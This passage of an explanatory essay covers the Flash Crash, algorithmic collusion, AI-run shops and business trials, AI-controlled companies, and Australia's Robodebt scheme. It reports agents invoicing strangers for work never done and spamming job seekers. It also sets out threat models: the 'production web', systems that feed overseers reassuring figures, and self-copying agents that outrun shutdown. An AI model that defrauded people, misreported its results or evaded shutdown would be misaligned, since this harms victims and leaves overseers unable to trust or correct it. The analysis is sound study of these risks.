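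At that moment the futures exchange's computer stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This safeguard takes effect automatically when a chain of waiting sell orders is about to push the E-mini's price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Trading then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day. The price steadied and soon began to rise, although the program went on selling until about 2:51.

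Some shares traded at their most extreme prices after the pause. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Many firms had switched off their trading systems, and the only offers left for some shares were placeholder quotes that dealers had posted to satisfy a rule and never expected anyone to accept. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

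### How selling led to more selling

The selling program was flawed because it treated trading volume as a sign of how many buyers there were. Volume also rises when traders resell the same contracts to each other, and the program's own sales gave them more contracts to resell.

Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute. The program sells 9 per cent of that, or 900, in the first minute. If each of these changes hands 15 times before it reaches a buyer who wants to keep it, the program adds 13,500 to the volume, bringing it to 23,500. In the second minute it sells 9 per cent of 23,500, or 2,115. Suppose also that buyers who want to keep their contracts will take 1,000 a minute at the current price, and that every further 1,000 pushes the price down by 0.5 per cent of its starting level.

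| Minute | Contracts sold if each changes hands 5 times | Price since the start | Contracts sold if each changes hands 15 times | Price since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | unchanged | 900 | unchanged |
| 2 | 1,305 | −0.2% | 2,115 | −0.6% |
| 3 | 1,487 | −0.4% | 3,755 | −1.9% |
| 4 | 1,569 | −0.7% | 5,970 | −4.4% |

If *k* is the number of times each contract changes hands, the volume in any minute is 10,000 + 0.09*k* × the previous minute's volume. When *k* is 5, the program's sales level off at about 1,640 a minute and it finishes in about 45 minutes. When *k* is above 1/0.09, or about 11, sales grow without limit, and at 15 the program sells all 75,000 contracts within eight minutes. Only the other traders' behaviour differs between the two cases, so the program's designers could have tested it on many ordinary days without seeing the problem. An instruction to stop after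 a 1 per cent fall would have halted it in the third minute.

The numbers are invented. On the day of the crash, falling prices also caused further sales directly, because many investors had left standing orders to sell if a share dropped below a set price.

### The dispute over the cause

Many people blamed the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this in *The Flash Crash*, using records of which account made each E-mini trade. Out of more than 15,000 accounts, they classed 16 as high-frequency traders because, in the three days before the crash, these were the most active of the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. Their trading pattern did not change as prices fell on 6 May. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while long-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought in the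 minutes before the crash. So the high-frequency traders probably didn't start the fall, but they could not absorb it, and they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause as prices dropped further.

This supports the regulators' account, but less strongly than it seems to, because the regulators had relied partly on an early version of the same research and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors.

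Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, suggest that the links between markets failed. Normally, when futures become cheaper than the shares they represent, traders buy the futures and sell the shares until the prices match. If that stops, a large seller can reach only the buyers in one market. This would explain how a $4.1 billion order could overwhelm the E-mini, where several million contracts normally changed hands in a day. Similarly, INSEAD Knowledge reports that the first individual shares to crash were those whose prices had first drifted apart on different exchanges.

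In April 2015 British police arrested a human suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, a Londoner who traded futures on his own account. He had been spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps away from the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved. On 6 May 2010 it changed these orders more than 81,000 times, and they made up 20 to 29 per cent of all visible sell orders. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders. In 2020, after he had helped the government find other market cheats, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no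 jail for spoofing* (2020).

But Sarao's program cancelled those orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash* (a third paper with that title), examined the full list of orders millisecond by millisecond. They found that large orders so far from the current price had little or no effect on later prices, and they thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. He pleaded guilty to breaking the law, but that doesn't mean prices would have held without him. The large sale in a nervous market remains the better explanation.

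People also disagree about what ended the fall. CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, credits its own five-second pause in trading. Aldrich and colleagues point out that reports of trades in a popular index fund had been reaching the market later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and the market immediately began to recover. They don't settle whether the pause, the labels or both ended the fall.

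The regulators could subpoena every firm involved and had records of every trade, but they still needed almost five months to write their account. Researchers without access to the trading programs were still arguing about the cause years later. Failures in a state run by AI agents would be at least as hard to explain, and if the state were unregulated, nobody outside it could demand the records.

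### Price bands and trading halts

After the crash, American regulators limited how far prices could move before trading had to stop, but they did not ban fast trading. In June 2010 the exchanges began testing five-minute halts in single shares, and in May 2012 the SEC approved a more precise system, as its *Investor Bulletin* records. The system is meant for the kind of price move seen on 6 May, according to FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan*. For most large companies' shares, nobody may trade more than 5 per cent above or below the average price of the past five minutes. If a share has averaged 40 dollars, it can trade only between 38 and 42 dollars, so a sale at one cent is impossible. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

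The SEC's market-wide rule also stops all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The index fell by more than 8 per cent on the afternoon of the Flash Crash, so the present rule would have stopped trading.

The price bands caused trouble of their own on 24 August 2015, when stopping trading in one part of the market left other parts without the information they needed. Nearly half of the shares that exchange-traded funds held had not opened for trading on the New York Stock Exchange, partly because of safeguards, so traders could not work out what the funds were worth. Fund prices plunged, which set off more halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 funds and similar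 products.

China had a worse experience. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that closed its stock market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, the market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator suspended the rule.

The American market-wide halts worked better in March 2020, when the pandemic triggered them four times in eight trading days. On 16 March the halt came one second after trading opened. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts calmed trading without causing harm. The group's members came from the exchanges and large trading firms, which had helped to run the system the group was judging. But *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also found a stabilising effect overall, although prices swung more just after trading reopened.

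A pause can't remove a good reason to sell. On three of those four days in March, the S&P 500 closed below the level that had triggered the halt. In South Korea, trading stops for 20 minutes after a fall of 8 per cent. A separate rule briefly restricts program trading when futures prices swing suddenly, as Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) explains. The main Korean index set off the 20-minute halt on 28 July 2026 and again the next day, when investors were selling chip makers' shares because they doubted that spending on AI would pay off. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) counted the second halt as the eighth. Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) reports that both Korean markets stopped again on 15 October. Halts are most useful against a fall like the one in 2010,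 when Accenture's shares traded at a cent and investors needed only a few minutes to see that they were worth more.

### Traders that learn

The trading programs of 2010 followed rules that people had written. Newer ones learn from data, and many firms may buy their models from the same few suppliers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025 that such firms could take similar positions and then all sell at once in a crisis. The committee also said that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

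The evidence on herding is mixed. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve, gave language models a laboratory test designed for human traders. Each participant received a private hint about an asset's value and saw what earlier participants did. The models relied on their own hints more than people had, so they followed the crowd less, but they could be led to herd when explicitly told to maximise profit. The test does not cover funds that run the same model on the same news feed. Those funds have no private hints, and they could all sell together without copying one another, just as the five voting copies could all make the same mistake.

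Collusion requires traders to hold back. Suppose two funds both know that a share is underpriced. If both buy slowly, the price rises slowly and each earns 6 million a day. If one buys fast, it earns 8 million that day and the other earns 2 million. If both buy fast, each earns 4 million. On any single day, a fund earns more by buying fast, whatever the other does. But if a sudden price rise makes both funds buy fast for the next ten days, the fund that bought fast first gains 2 million on the first day and loses 20 million over the next ten, compared with what it would have earned if both had kept buying slowly.

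Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple learning programs in a simulated market arrived at strategies of this kind by trial and error, without communicating or being told to collude. They also found a cruder route to the same result. If a program tries aggressive trading, happens to lose money and then avoids it, it never learns that aggressive trading is usually profitable. When all the programs learn this way, they trade cautiously and earn more than they would in competition. Prices then carry less information, and the programs' extra profits come at other investors' expense. Real markets have more kinds of trader than this simulation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But cartel law mostly applies to agreements, and these programs never made one.

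The same could happen among AI agents that bid for government contracts. The health ministry's agent would see five separate bids for an ambulance contract, all somewhat too high, and no record of the firms contacting each other.

### What an economy cannot pause

Much of what happened in 2010 could happen wherever automated systems respond to one another. A tax agency's agents might demand earlier payment from firms that look short of cash, and bank agents might cut lending to firms that owe tax. Each action would make the firms look weaker to the other agents. Every agent could be following its instructions correctly, as the fast traders were, and testing the agents one at a time would reveal no fault.

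The market's recovery is harder to reproduce. It had buyers outside the loop who had their own money and their own estimates of what companies were worth. An economy of companies without human managers, all using similar models to value things, might have few such buyers. Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades because a trade is a database entry and few people had yet acted on it. But a worker may already have spent a mistaken wage payment on rent, and reversing it would take money from a landlord who did nothing wrong.

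A payment system can stop for five minutes at night with little harm, but after two days people can't buy food. An electricity grid can't stop for five seconds, because supply has to match demand continuously. On 28 April 2025, rising voltage in Spain caused power plants to disconnect automatically to protect their equipment. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher, and within about a minute most of Spain and Portugal had no electricity. Engineers didn't fully restore it until the next morning. The devices that disconnected the plants had the same purpose as a trading halt, but they removed plants the rest of the grid needed.

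When one army pauses, the other side doesn't have to. If two countries' drones each move closer whenever the other's do, a pause by one side may look like an opportunity to attack. If a missile strike was a mistake, no authority can cancel it afterwards. The two governments would have to agree on a pause in advance and trust each other to keep to it.

An AGI-controlled state could still set its banks and ministries to pause automatically in a crisis, since the trading pause at 2:45:28 needed no human decision. It would also have to notice when a rule for pausing did harm, as officials outside the trading system did in China. They saw that their new rule was making investors sell, and they suspended it after four days.

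## Companies run by AI agents and the shop called Project Vend

The trading programs in the Flash Crash each did one job for firms that people ran. AI agents could run the firms themselves, and competition might push owners to allow it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this could end in a "production web", a network of automated companies that can operate without people.

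In his story, software makers start selling a management assistant that studies a company's cash flow and messages, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff. An ambulance maker that used it might answer the health ministry's tender in an hour while its rivals took a week, so they would have to automate too or lose the contracts.

Deals between two automated companies close fastest, so these companies trade more and more with one another. Builders, power companies, suppliers of materials and robot factories eventually provide each other with everything they need. One company writes software that improves the management software. Most human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap.

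By then nobody can follow what the companies are doing. They pay each other in digital currencies that leave no records for auditors to follow. Competition law deals mainly with harm to consumers, and prices are low, so regulators have no case. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. When people see the danger, the factories are well defended and supply most of what people live on. Production continues until it has used up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

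Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate as well and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones give in. All three end the same way because competition drives each step, no matter who takes it. He therefore thinks that fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough, and that societies also need ways to reduce the pressure to compete.

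Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, gave a related account in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expects AI to make institutions much better at reaching goals they can measure, and to widen the gap between those goals and what people want. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by discouraging reports instead of preventing crime, and a company can raise its profit by manipulating customers and regulators instead of making better products. At first people notice the difference and correct the target, but later they can't, because the information they would need comes from systems that have learned to produce reassuring figures.

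But Christiano doubted part of Critch's story. He questioned why wealth would stop reaching shareholders if each company's AI did what they wanted. Competition rewards reinvestment, but that alone doesn't cut people off. Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year. One company pays half its profit to shareholders and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another pays out a tenth and grows by 18 per cent. If they start with equal capital, the second has 89 per cent of the combined total after 30 years. By then it also pays its shareholders more, because a tenth of its profit is larger than half of its rival's.

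So the production web harms people only if something else goes wrong. Most people might own no shares, or the AI managers might not do what the owners want. Boards could also give up control one after another. A board that meets its AI manager every week is at a disadvantage if its rivals stop doing so, so boards might all stop even if every one of them would prefer that they all continued.

### A fridge in an office

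The story depends on AI being able to run a company. In the best-documented test, Anthropic worked with the AI safety company Andon Labs to put its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop opened in early 2025 with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. In *Project Vend*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the agent's instructions, under which it had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

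The agent chose what to stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the office messaging system. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. The agent could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' employees filled the fridge and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold cola for $3 next to a fridge where staff could take the same drink for free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After someone asked for a tungsten cube, many orders for metal cubes followed. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and its biggest loss came from selling them for less than it had paid.

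Customers also talked the agent into discounts and free goods. It offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although they were about 99 per cent of its customers. With that discount, an item that cost the shop $2 and was priced at $2.50 would sell for only $1.88. When an employee pointed out the problem, the agent announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

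On 31 March the agent reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never worked out exactly what triggered this. The agent did find suppliers for unusual products quickly, and it refused orders for dangerous ones. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent, but better tools and models could probably fix most of the failures.

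### Better tools and a lenient manager

That forecast was largely right. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent now had a customer database, a browser for comparing suppliers and a stock list that showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before ordering. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

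One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Selling below cost was therefore a fault of that model and its tools, and is little evidence of what AI can do now.

An AI chief executive, which Anthropic added to set targets and enforce discipline, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop just as much. When the shopkeeper asked permission to treat a customer leniently, the executive agreed about eight times out of nine. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic points out that both ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots, which was also the weakness of the five voting copies.

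Customers could still fool both agents. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to sign until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for a certain name for the chief executive. The shopkeeper then announced that a member of staff called Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people supervising the project had to reverse the appointment. Anthropic also lent the system to *The Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock. The machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

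Project Vend's customers tried to trick the shop, which is unusual for an office shop. Governments also deal with people who try to cheat them, such as tax evaders and dishonest contractors, and these people have much more to gain than a customer who gets a free tungsten cube.

### The trials of 2026

AI agents now do well in simulated business. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year, with suppliers that try to cheat it and customers who demand refunds. As of September 2026, the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with about $15,500 on average. The best models worked as steadily at the end of the year as at the start, so they have largely overcome the early trouble with staying on course over long periods, at least in simulation.

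Real businesses have been harder for agents to run. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, held interviews by phone and made the offers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) adds that it arranged electricity, internet and a permit for outdoor seating. But it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days it ordered bread too late. Andon Labs thinks that earlier orders had dropped out of the limited text the model can process at one time. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the baristas put the agent's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", and that it ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove.

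In November the café was still unprofitable. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Many cafés run by people also lose money in their first year, and nobody has run a human-managed café nearby for comparison, but almost any café would fail with fewer than ten sales a day.

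Andon Labs published its newest trial on 5 December. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* let three leading models each start five real online businesses of their own devising. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, sets out the terms. Each business got $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and web hosting. The models could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models:

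| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Claude sold funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but only 1.7 per cent of people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent, the same clicks would have brought in about $940 more. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, that would have nearly covered Claude's total loss of $1,013.

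The trial shows that in late 2026 the best public models can set up a real business and find some customers, but do not yet reliably make a profit. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the result doesn't rule out that AI agents can run a company.

### Owners, customers, creditors and courts

A company that people run has to satisfy its owners, customers, creditors and the courts. In the trials, it was mostly the owners who disciplined the agents. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. One billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and disabled the accounts. If the agents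 had had no owner, the invoices would have stood until a victim or the payment company objected.

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, also still has owners behind it, though an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, lists orders, art deals and staff schedules that no human approved first. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the agent had lost track of the lateness policy it had written itself, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). After repeated warnings, the agent recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer,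 so a worker with a grievance can sue the company.

Customers discipline a shop by staying away, as they have in Stockholm. This works if they can judge what they are buying. But customers also reward a shop for giving goods away, which is how the office customers nearly ruined theirs.

Creditors rely on insolvency to stop a company that can't pay its debts, but insolvency also limits what the company can lose, which can make reckless bets attractive. Suppose a company has $1,000 of its own money and can take a gamble with an even chance of winning $5,000 or losing $10,000. On average the gamble loses $2,500. But the company can lose only its $1,000, so the gamble is worth $2,000 on average to its owners, and creditors bear the other $9,000 if it fails. Human directors face the same temptation, but they risk losing their careers or being banned from running companies. An AI agent whose instructions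 mention only the bank balance has no career to lose, and copies of it can go on running other companies.

Courts can fine a company and seize its property, but only after the harm is done and only if there is a defendant. So it matters whether the law lets a company exist with no people behind it.

### Can an AI control a company in law?

Company law ordinarily requires a person to be in charge. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, every director of a corporation must be a human being. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in articles from 2014 onwards that a limited liability company (LLC) can avoid this requirement. American states let an LLC's owners, called members, settle almost everything about its management in a private agreement.

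In Bayern's method, a person sets up a company as its only member, then signs an agreement that commits the company to do whatever a piece of software decides. The person transfers money or property to the company and finally resigns as a member. The company still exists, and it can own things and make contracts under the software's control. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern thought careful drafting might prevent this in some states, or that two such companies could own each other.

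Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied that this stretches the statutes and that courts would be unlikely to accept it. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought it would work and found it alarming, because criminals could use such companies and because states that compete for registration fees have little reason to close the loophole. No court has settled the matter. In 2021, Wyoming moved partway towards Bayern's position with a law that lets an algorithm manage certain limited liability companies, though these still have members.

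An owner can hand over control without the trick, by keeping all the shares, letting an agent make every decision and never reading the accounts. There would still be someone to hold legally responsible, but until something went wrong, the company would run just as it would without an owner.

### Agents that pay their own bills

An agent might also operate without a company. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines AI systems that earn enough to pay for their own computing and keep operating after their makers lose interest. It describes four levels of independence. At the first, a sponsor pays the agent's bills and can shut it down by closing an account. At the second, the agent holds its own money, probably in a cryptocurrency wallet, and its expected revenue at least covers the cost of models, tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. It still depends on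 one hosting company, which can switch it off. At the third, the agent rents new servers and copies itself onto them. At the fourth, it also rewrites its own methods when the old ones stop working.

Copying protects such agents only if new copies start faster than hosting companies remove old ones. Suppose there are ten copies, and each starts a new one every 20 days on average, a rate of 5 per cent a day. If hosting companies shut down 4 per cent of the copies each day, the number grows by 1 per cent a day and is close to 400 after a year. If they shut down 6 per cent, probably none will be left after a year. A small improvement in policing can therefore determine whether the copies survive, provided the hosting companies can recognise them.

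Qu and colleagues call such agents a near-term possibility. The trials suggest that the second level is still an obstacle, since Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used about $2,800 worth of computing and earned nothing. But an agent doesn't have to be good at business in general if it finds one profitable niche, which might be fraud. Agents that adapt in search of revenue may drift into crime because it pays better, even if their makers had harmless aims.

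The paper considers giving such an agent a limited legal identity, so that it could be sued, have its funds frozen and be required to carry insurance. It warns that this could shield the people behind the agent, and recommends keeping them liable too. Freezing funds is also difficult if only the agent holds the key to its wallet, and the only remaining limit on the agent might then be running out of money.

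### Why a state is not wound up

When a company fails, a court or its creditors can sell what is left, its customers go elsewhere and its workers look for other jobs. This is painful, but it limits the damage from bad management and lets better firms take over. The production web is frightening because people couldn't close companies they depended on for food, so this limit would disappear.

A state is already in that position. Argentina has defaulted on its debts nine times, and nobody has wound it up. When Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, a judge supervised the reduction of its debts while the city government kept running, because 700,000 people still needed water and police. No bankruptcy judge oversees a national government, which can also keep a failing ministry going for decades by raising taxes or printing money. The café in Stockholm, by contrast, will close when Andon Labs stops paying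 for it.

Andon Labs could start 15 businesses in a week, see all of them lose money, and lose less than $3,000 in total, excluding computing costs. A country has only one tax office and one army, so it can't experiment with them in the same way. It can try out AI agents in a single town first, but only while someone other than the agents can end the trial.

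## Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debts

Australia tried out its automated debt scheme before extending it to the whole country, but nobody properly evaluated the trial. Under the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, the government used a computer program between July 2015 and November 2019 to find people who might have been overpaid welfare benefits, and then demanded the money back. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, records that the scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

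The program compared tax records with welfare records and applied fixed rules, without using AI. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, which observed that such rules would stay in force until a person changed them. The central rule was simple enough for anyone to check by hand, but the government took more than four years to abandon it.

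### A year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. The program divided that sum evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and lives on benefits of A$600 a fortnight for the other 13. Under a simplified income test, benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. This person correctly reported no income while on benefits and owes nothing. But the scheme spread the A$26,000 evenly across the year, as if the person had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. That income would have reduced each benefit payment by 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425, making a debt of A$5,525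 over 13 fortnights. The scheme often added a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the debt to A$6,077.50.

Averaging gives the same debt for anyone with the same annual pay and the same time on benefits. Here are three people who each earned A$26,000 and told the welfare office they had earned nothing while on benefits:

| | Pay per fortnight before benefits | Pay per fortnight on benefits | Real overpayment | Debt from averaging |
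|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job | A$2,000 | nothing | nothing | A$5,525 |
| Hid a steady job | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| Hid a new job | nothing | A$2,000 | A$7,800 | A$5,525 |

The first person was honest, and the third, who was entitled to no benefit, wrongly keeps A$2,275. The three can be told apart from their payslips but not from an annual total. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unreliable for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

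Deanna Amato was one of those students. She worked at a café in the 2011–12 tax year, began full-time study in February 2012 and became eligible for a student benefit in March. According to the *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) in her later court case, she earned A$24,811 that year, an average of about A$950 a fortnight. In 2018 the government decided she owed A$2,754. It had sent eight letters to an address she had left years before, and she learned of the debt only when it took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she sued, officials asked her old employer and her bank for the real figures. She had been overpaid by A$1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Deanna Amato's robo-debt case* (2019).

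Her case did have a human in the loop. A compliance officer phoned her twice, got no answer, and applied the averaged income less than an hour after the second call. The department's manual told officers to treat the average as accurate enough in that situation. It also barred them from relying on the income she had reported in 2012, which was almost perfectly correct, unless they could verify it in conversation with her. A legal duty of human oversight like the European Union's would have done little to help Amato, because the officer was following the same faulty rule as the program.

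### How the checks disappeared

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and welfare records only prompted further investigation. Each year officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the tax figure counted as evidence of a debt unless the recipient disproved it. After September 2016 the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, sent out 20,000 notices a week.

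The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaging. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

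Checking a small sample of decisions each week would probably have exposed the error within weeks because it was so common, though such samples can easily miss rare errors. But the reviewers would have had to compare the debts with payslips. If they had only checked whether staff and software had followed the rules, they would have approved nearly all of the debts.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law, because the law used actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. By 3 March, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that said no new law was needed and that the way of assessing income would stay the same, which was false. The commission pointed out that a change in the law would have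 had to apply to past years and would certainly have met opposition in parliament.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about the federal government, began looking into the scheme in January 2017. The Department of Social Services gave him new internal advice in favour of averaging, and withheld the 2014 advice until he pressed for it. It then told him, untruthfully, that the scheme had since been adjusted to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April, the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) criticised the system's usability, transparency and testing. But the Ombudsman had to rely on the departments for the facts, and the report itself accepted that the debts were accurate on the information available. Ministers went on citing it as proof that the scheme was lawful, which made the scheme harder to stop.

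People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services was supposed to consider appealing against such rulings if it disagreed with them. Instead, it complied in the cases it lost and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at this level, so few other recipients could have known about them.

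One ruling in 2018, which drew on an article by Professor Carney, a former tribunal member, did prompt the Department of Social Services to ask an outside law firm for advice. That August, the firm sent a draft advising that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

### What ended the scheme

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish the debt. The Department of Human Services then recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without having to defend averaging before a judge. It also followed the lawyers' suggestion to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who agreed in September that averaging was not enough without further evidence. That left the government without a defence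 in the second case, Amato. On 19 November the responsible minister announced that averaging alone would no longer be enough to raise a debt, and eight days later the court made orders in Amato's favour with the government's consent.

A class action began on the day of the minister's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on the main claim, and the government then promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million, mostly to compensate people for the time they had been without their money. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). He called the affair a "shameful chapter", but wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a likelier explanation than a conspiracy, and he saw little evidence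 that officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

He had not seen all the documents. The royal commission, which the government set up in August 2022 after a change of ruling party, obtained more than 958,000, including many that the government had not disclosed in the class action. Two members of the class used them to reopen the case, alleging that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. Justice Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. The allegation never went to trial, but Beach thought the case for it was stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems had become obvious.

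According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 are expected between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

### A correction that took five years

Robodebt is good evidence that a state can correct an automated decision. The government gave up the scheme, repaid the money and agreed to pay up to A$660 million more. The scheme was meant to save money but lost it, which gives later ministers a selfish reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to learn from bad experiences with automation in roughly this way.

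But averaging did not end until about five years after the lawyers' first warning and almost three years after the first wave of newspaper reports. Refunds could not make up for all the harm done in that time. The new settlement includes a category for people whose relative or partner died partly because of a false debt.

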